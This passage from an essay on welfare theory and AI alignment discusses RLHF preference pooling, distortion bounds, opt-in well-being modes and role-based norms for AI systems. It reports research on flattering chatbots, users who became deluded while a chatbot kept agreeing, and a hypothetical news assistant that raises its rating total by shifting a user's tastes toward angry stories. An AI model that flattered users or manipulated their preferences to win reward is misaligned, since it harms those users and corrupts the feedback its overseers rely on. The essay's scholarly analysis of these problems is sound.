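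The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* (2013) that people who count preferences should not treat life satisfaction scores as a measure of whether preferences are satisfied. The scores may appeal to them because each person judges her life by her own standards. But if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, a score is useful only if it goes up when someone's life becomes more like the one she prefers. A score can change for other reasons, such as her mood or the people she compares herself with. It can also fail to reflect whether she has what she most wants. Judy, whose friends hid the collapse of her life's work from her, might have given her life a 9 in her last month. Adler thinks asking people which life they would choose is a more direct way to learn what they prefer.

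This seems right, although direct questions have their own problems, as the public's fear of blindness shows. Benjamin and colleagues, in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), propose using both kinds of survey. They listed 136 aspects of well-being and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between options that gave them more of one aspect or more of another. They used the choices to estimate how much people care about a small improvement in each aspect. The estimates were high for aspects related to family, health, security, freedom and living by one's values, and also for happiness and life satisfaction.

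A government could then ask people regularly how they are doing on each aspect. The change in someone's well-being would be roughly

m₁Δa₁ + m₂Δa₂ + … + mₙΔaₙ,

where Δaᵢ is the change in aspect i and mᵢ is its weight. Suppose a woman gives a point of purpose a weight of 3 and a point of happiness a weight of 2. If a new job gives her one more point of purpose and one less of happiness, the formula counts it as an improvement of 1. A hedonist would say that she is worse off.

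The list also makes double counting easy. Better health often makes people happier, so a survey that covers both may count some of the gain twice. Including the happiness of a person's family on the list brings back the problem Ng described.

Even so, the method would help in rating disabilities. A healthy person who rates life with a colostomy has to guess how it would feel and decide how much that matters. With separate surveys, patients could report their mood and how much control they have over their daily lives, and the public would only have to say how much each matters. The patients' good mood would then count in full, and so would anything they had lost.

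## Whose values should an AI system serve?

Two people in an online discussion disagreed about what a very powerful AI system should aim at. One wanted it to work out what everybody prefers and combine the results, perhaps under the control of elected representatives. This person thought a theory such as utilitarianism leaves out too much of what people care about to be a safe goal for a machine. The other replied that everyone wants to be happy and nobody wants to suffer, and that people who say otherwise are confused.

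The defender of preferences and the defender of happiness each thought the other's approach could force people into artificial bliss. The defender of preferences asked what would stop a system that aimed at happiness from drugging everyone or stimulating their brains. The defender of happiness answered that many people would hate this, and that an AI system should be like a good friend, who wishes people well but leaves their happiness to them. The defender of happiness added that a system that followed the majority would stimulate everyone's brain if most people wanted that, even if some objected. The defender of preferences conceded the point but did not expect a majority to want this.

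Both worries are reasonable, but the defender of preferences can give the better answer. The objectors would stop being unhappy once the stimulation began, so a system that counted only feelings would have little reason to spare them. A system that counted preferences could leave out external preferences, such as the majority's wishes about other people's brains, and let each person decide about their own brain.

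The defender of preferences also argued that people could switch off a system that followed their preferences if they came to dislike it. If a system had a fixed goal, switching it off would never serve that goal. Being able to switch the system off is an advantage of following preferences, as long as the system can't change what people prefer.

Neither of them said much about how a system would find out what people want. Chatbot developers mostly find out by asking people to compare replies.

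### Pooling the ratings

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People called raters compare two replies to the same request and say which they prefer. The developer uses their answers to train a reward model, a program that scores replies. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies with high scores, without letting its writing change too much.

The standard reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply a to reply b is

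e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

where r(a) and r(b) are the scores. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 1.39 means an 80 per cent chance. Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' answers.

This makes sense if all the raters want the same thing and sometimes slip. If they want different things, an 80 per cent share is ambiguous. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American teenagers on applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else. Suppose the two possible replies are worth this much to a hundred students:

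| | Explains the grant | Gives essay tips instead |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 80 richer students | 5 | 6 |
| Each of 20 poorer students | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 5.2 |

Explaining the grant is better on average, but 80 per cent of the raters choose the essay tips. The reward model therefore scores the tips 1.39 higher, as if all the ratings came from a single student who preferred the tips four times out of five. No real student has those preferences. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

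Now suppose the poorer students hardly cared, and valued the replies at 3 and 2 instead of 10 and 2. The essay tips would then be better on average, by 5.2 to 4.6, but the raters would make the same choices. Nobody who saw only those choices could tell the two situations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method that uses only pooled choices can always rank replies by their average value.

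With more than two replies, the reward model ranks them by how often each one wins against the others on average. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, and it amounts to giving points for each place in people's rankings, as the group of a hundred did with X, Y and Z. If those were three replies, and everyone compared every pair and always chose the one they preferred, the results would be:

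| Reply | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y gets the highest score and, by coincidence, also has the highest summed preference, 660 against 360 for X. If each of the sixty valued X at 20 instead of 6, the total for X would rise to 1,200, but the ratings would not change. The reward model would still score Y highest, even though X had the larger total and most people preferred X to Y. As before, X would win if Z were removed, so a developer can change which of two replies the chatbot gives by changing which other replies the raters see.

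Raters can also gain by lying. Suppose the sixty say they like Y least, when they really like it second best. Y's average falls to 40 per cent, Z's rises to 50, and X wins with 60. To do this, the sixty would have to organise themselves and guess how everybody else will answer. A single rater among thousands can do little, but a company or a political movement with many supporters might manage it.

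Pooling can work. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank replies by average value if the hidden differences between raters act like ordinary random noise that affects every reply in the same way. Tiredness and lapses of attention may roughly meet this condition, but a student's family income doesn't, because it matters a great deal to the value of advice about grants and hardly at all to that of advice about commas.

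### Keeping track of disagreement

A reward model can give each reply a range of scores instead of a single score, and the range is wide when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on pairs of replies. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, but the data given to the reward models didn't include which standard the raters had used. The researchers then checked how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on requests designed to trick chatbots.

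| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone was no better than chance at recognising a helpful reply. The model with ranges preferred harmful replies about half as often as the ordinary combined model did, and was only slightly worse at recognising helpful ones. The experiment tested reward models from 2023 rather than finished chatbots, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

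The method could also help when people disagree. Judging a reply by the low end of its range resembles asking how bad it is for whoever likes it least. In the Pell Grant example, the worst score for explaining the grant is 5 and the worst for the essay tips is 2, so the chatbot would explain the grant. But a few people who loathed a harmless reply could then keep everyone else from getting it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

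### How much pooling can lose

The students in these examples always choose the reply they prefer. Real people are less consistent, so their choices give some information about how much they care. Someone who slightly prefers one reply will pick it a little more than half the time, while someone who strongly prefers it will almost always pick it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much of that information remains after pooling. They give each reply a utility between 0 and 1 for each user. A user chooses reply x over reply y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The number β is the same for everyone, and a high β means that choices follow utilities closely. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility it could have achieved to the average utility it does achieve. A distortion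 of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get only a third of the average utility they could have had.

Suppose β is 5 and a chatbot has a thousand users. For ten of them, reply A is worth 1 and every other reply is worth nothing. For the remaining 990, A is worth nothing and every other reply is worth 0.004. Each of the ten picks A over another reply 99.3 per cent of the time. Each of the 990 picks A 49.5 per cent of the time, because the difference barely matters to them. Across all thousand users, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other reply.

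The ratings look like a thousand coin tosses, so a method that uses only one comparison from each user can't identify A. If there are many other replies, it will almost certainly choose one of those. The total utility is then 990 × 0.004, or 3.96, about two-fifths of the 10 that A would have given.

By this kind of argument, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

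(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. If users make more comparisons, the same limit applies to any method that rarely chooses a reply that loses to every other reply. Most sensible voting rules meet this condition.

RLHF does worse than this limit. When β is large, its distortion can be about twice the limit, even if the developer doesn't restrict how much training changes the chatbot. In practice, the developer keeps the chatbot's writing close to what it was before training, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits the pairs of replies that raters saw most often, and it may get the order wrong for two replies that they rarely compared. If those two are the only replies the chatbot can realistically give, training pushes it towards the worse one.

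Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of all comparisons. This protects users because the mix can't lose to the best one either. Let A be the average utility of the chosen mix and B that of the best mix, and let p be the chance that a user prefers a reply from the first to a reply from the second. Gölz and colleagues show that

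p − ½ ≤ β(A/4 − ℓB), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Since p is at least one half, the right-hand side can't be negative, so B/A is at most 1/(4ℓ), the same as the limit above.

These are worst cases, and they do not show how much ordinary users lose. Gölz and colleagues point out that the same problem affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by pooling users' choices between anonymous replies. The top-ranked chatbot may be much less useful on average than one below it.

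If we recorded who made each choice and had each person compare the same pairs often enough, the pattern of their choices would show how strongly they preferred each reply. But comparing one person with another would still depend on the assumption that β is the same for everyone. A decisive man who always picks the reply he slightly prefers would seem to care intensely, and a hesitant woman would seem indifferent to something that matters a great deal to her. Ng's method for adding up pleasures had a similar fault, because it counted a wine taster's fine palate as greater enjoyment.

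### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

Even a perfect method of pooling would only collect what raters like when they read a reply. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think this is good enough when people can judge the result straight away, for instance by running code. They think it works badly when people ask for help with a relationship, a hard decision or a long-term goal, where the answer someone wants to hear may not help them.

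Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots endorse questionable views and protect users' self-image far more often than people do. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering chatbots make users more dependent on them and less inclined to act for others' benefit. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily take personal advice from chatbots, but that their well-being doesn't improve as a result.

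Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister. In one reply the chatbot agrees with him, and in another it asks how she would describe the quarrel. He rates the first reply higher, but he hopes to make up with her before their mother's birthday, so the second serves his intention better. His informed preference may also favour the second, since he might change his rating if he knew that the first would keep them apart for another year. A hedonist would add up how the man feels over the whole year and would probably favour the second too. By any of these standards, his rating is poor evidence of what is good for him.

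His sister's feelings matter too, but she can't rate the reply. Anderson and colleagues object that developers measure individual users' satisfaction but rarely the effects on anyone else.

If the man knows all this and still wants comfort tonight, the two grounds can support different replies. Someone who counts informed preferences can give him the flattering reply, at least if we leave aside his sister. A hedonist has to consider whether the comfort of one evening outweighs a year of loneliness.

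For the same reason, the finding about advice doesn't show that the advice was useless. A woman who is leaving the family firm may want help telling her parents honestly, whether or not she feels better afterwards. But the finding is evidence against the assumption that people who follow a chatbot's advice must be happier for it.

Anderson and colleagues also use press reports about people who became deluded while a chatbot kept agreeing with them. In one case, a speculative late-night conversation took over a user's life for days. The user was sleeping and eating badly, admitted to growing stress and asked the chatbot for sanity checks, but it carried on with the same story. In other cases, families called the emergency services. Such reports show that this can happen, but not how often it does or whether these people would have become ill without a chatbot.

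Not all users like flattery. OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its chatbot too flattering, and Anderson and colleagues note that users complained about the excessive praise, then complained again when the chatbot became cold. These may well have been different users. If so, a developer that gives everyone the same chatbot manner will displease one group or the other, however well it measures the average preference.

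### Choosing to be challenged

Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer at least one optional mode designed for users' long-term well-being. The user would also pick a role for the chatbot: a concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. The developer would judge the mode by what happens over weeks or longer, such as whether she regrets a decision, makes progress towards her goals, gets on better with other people or has more accurate beliefs.

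This is much harder than collecting ratings. Few users report back weeks later, and by then many other things will have happened to them, so the developer can't easily tell which reply helped. Developers also earn money when people keep using their products, and sometimes the best thing for a user would be to stop. Anderson and colleagues think psychologists' existing questionnaires could measure several of the outcomes.

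The paper does not say whether well-being is happiness or getting what one wants. It mentions Aristotle's idea of a flourishing life, and a woman in labour who is in great pain and also extremely happy. Its list of outcomes draws on several views of welfare. For example, regret depends on what a person wants, while accurate beliefs might appear on an objective list of what is good for people.

This lets people with different theories support the proposal, but the outcomes can conflict. Suppose a man has spent ten happy years on a novel that no publisher will want. An honest coach would make his beliefs more accurate but might end his progress towards a goal he loves. The developer can't resolve this conflict by measuring every outcome, because somebody has to decide how much each one counts. The novelist is probably the best person to ask, before he shows the coach his manuscript. The developer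 would then be treating him as Haybron and Tiberius want officials to treat citizens, according to what he values in his own life.

Anderson and colleagues include safeguards against paternalism. Users have to choose the mode, the developer has to state what it aims at, the chatbot has to explain why it disagrees, and users can overrule it. They add that heavy-handed guidance often makes people resist or leave.

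Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, make a similar distinction between "consented guidance" and "technocratic imposition". Several of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They want AI systems to support human flourishing but warn that a developer could build in its own unstated values, push users towards a narrow way of life and call the result benevolent. In their view, one user may authorise a system to help her act on her deeper goals, and another may prefer a system that simply follows instructions.

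Consent is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but a chatbot is less effective if the user can overrule it. Suppose a man asks his coach to stop him writing to his former girlfriend, then tells it at two in the morning to drop the subject and draft a message. If it obeys, it has still given him a reason not to write and a moment's delay, which may be enough. If it refuses, it holds him to an earlier preference against a later one, much as Margo's doctors would have done by following her document. Anderson and colleagues let him overrule the coach. That seems right in most cases, because the coach can't tell whether he is being weak-willed or has changed his mind, and he can write the message himself.

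An opt-in mode also helps only those who turn it on. People tend to keep default settings, and someone who enjoys being flattered has little reason to look for another mode. A developer could reach more people by making the well-being mode the default and letting users turn it off. This would be a nudge of the kind Thaler and Sunstein recommend, and it would raise Sugden's question of whether these users have any settled preference about being challenged.

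### Wants that the system has changed

All of this assumes that people's preferences already exist for the system to discover. But people form many preferences partly through what they read and whom they talk to, and some people now spend hours talking to chatbots. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers who train a system on a person's preferences usually treat those preferences as fixed. Once the preferences change, it is unclear what it would mean for the system to serve them.

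Suppose an assistant chooses which news a woman sees, and she rates it out of 10 each month. She would always give local news a 6. She would give angry political stories a 5 for the first three months, then acquire a taste for them and give them a 9.

| | First three months | Next nine months | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 3 × 6 = 18 | 9 × 6 = 54 | 72 |
| Angry political stories | 3 × 5 = 15 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 96 |

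If the developer trains the assistant to get the highest total, it will learn to show her the angry stories, even if nobody at the company wanted that. The assistant gets a higher total by making her easier to please than by serving the tastes she had.

Parfit's test for choosing between the party and *King Lear* gives the wrong answer here. It favours the angry stories, because she would come to like them more than she ever liked local news. Counting only the preferences she had at the start would avoid this, but then the assistant could never help her discover anything, even though she might be delighted to find that she likes jazz.

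A better question is whether she would agree to the change if someone described it to her beforehand. She would probably say yes to jazz and no to becoming angry about politics. This is close to Yudkowsky's rule that a helpful friend should go no further than the other person would readily accept. The rule is harder to apply to gradual changes, since she might accept each day's news but reject the whole year's.

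If angry stories make a user miserable, a hedonist can object to them however highly the user rates them, which is an advantage over simply counting her preferences. But a hedonist has less reason to object if an AI assistant slowly persuades the user to stop hoping for a better job and she is content without one. Sen's worry about people who have adapted to hardship would then apply to her, with the assistant having caused the adaptation.

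The well-being mode is also open to this problem. A coach can reduce a user's regret by helping her choose well, or by convincing her afterwards that she did. The longer the developer tracks her regret, the more time the coach has to change her standards. Anderson and colleagues worry that small nudges may add up to harm that nobody notices in a single conversation, which is a good reason to measure outcomes over a long period. But the developer would also need a measure that the coach can't influence, such as what the user said at the start about which changes she would welcome.

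This weakens the argument about the off switch, because people can switch off a system that follows their preferences only if they still want to switch it off when they have a reason to.

### A household of five

Even an AI system that serves one person raises all these problems, and most systems affect several people. The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) describes a domestic robot in a home with a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. The robot can't always please everyone. The post also describes a system that advises soldiers in a battle, where the defence ministry that bought it, the officers, the ordinary soldiers and the civilians nearby all want different things.

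If the robot's maker relied on ratings and weighted them equally, the teenager would probably have the most influence, because he would use the robot most. The toddler and the grandparent might have none. The parents would have the final say only if somebody decided that paying for the robot, or being responsible for the others, entitled them to it. Counting happiness would at least include the toddler and the grandparent, since the robot might learn to recognise when they were distressed.

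One person replied to the post that this exaggerates the difficulty, because an AI system could concentrate on improvements that would please almost everyone, such as curing cancer. The post's author answered that people now disagree even about medical research to extend life, because some believe that death is natural and good. Someone else suggested obeying the relevant authorities within the limits of international human rights law. That would rule out many terrible outcomes, but it would give the robot little guidance on whether to let the teenager stay up late.

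The first reply seems right for most requests, since most of what people ask of an AI system harms nobody. But near-unanimity is as rare here as it was for the economists who relied on the Pareto principle, and the robot still has to act at bedtime when people disagree.

### Written rules and social roles

Developers use written principles as well as ratings. In constitutional AI, a method Laukkonen and colleagues describe, a model compares its own replies with a list of principles, and the developer uses the results to train it. Whoever writes the list may have more influence than thousands of raters.

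A developer could share this power by letting members of the public propose principles and vote on them. People can read and criticise a list of principles much more easily than the scores in a reward model. But such a vote has the same weaknesses as other votes. If the hundred students voted for what suited them, they would vote 80 to 20 against a rule about explaining grants. They might accept it if they voted for what they thought was fair to all applicants, or if they didn't know how much money their own families would have. The result would also depend on who could vote, and a chatbot may have users in countries where nobody was asked.

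Laukkonen and colleagues favour many centres of oversight, and want communities to be able to adapt AI systems to their own ideas of a good life rather than share one list of values. This protects a minority that is large enough to run its own system, but does less for someone who disagrees with her own community.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to stop aiming AI systems at the combined preferences of users, or of humanity. They argue that the sum of the preferences people express may not track their welfare, or what is morally acceptable. They also think developers mistake judgements for preferences when they pool raters' answers with other people's likes and dislikes. A rater who says that one reply is less harmful than another is applying a standard, and she may personally prefer the more harmful one.

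Their alternative is to give each system standards that suit its social role, and to have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A tutor and a shopping assistant would then follow different rules. A pupil may want only the answer to her homework, but she, her parents and her teachers could agree in advance that a tutor should help her work it out. The household could likewise agree that the robot will make tea for anyone who asks, but that only the parents can change bedtime.

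This has a clear advantage over adding up preferences. People who disagree about what makes life good can still agree on what a tutor is for, as they already agree on much of what they expect from a doctor or a bank clerk. Nobody has to measure and compare how strongly the teenager and his mother feel about bedtime.

But negotiation favours people who can hold out for what they want. A company that can withdraw its product has more bargaining power than a pupil, and a toddler can't negotiate at all. Another problem is that a general-purpose chatbot may act as a tutor, a friend and a legal adviser within ten minutes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that it should follow the ideal of a good assistant, but that ideal is harder to define than the role of a tutor.

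Some roles also require a view about welfare. Suppose the grandparent's wife has died, and he keeps asking the robot where she is. If it tells him, he grieves as though for the first time. If it says she is out shopping, he is content. His family might agree on what a good carer should say without settling whether comfort or truth is better for him. If he insisted before he became ill that nobody should ever lie to him, they will have to choose between what he wanted then and how he feels now.
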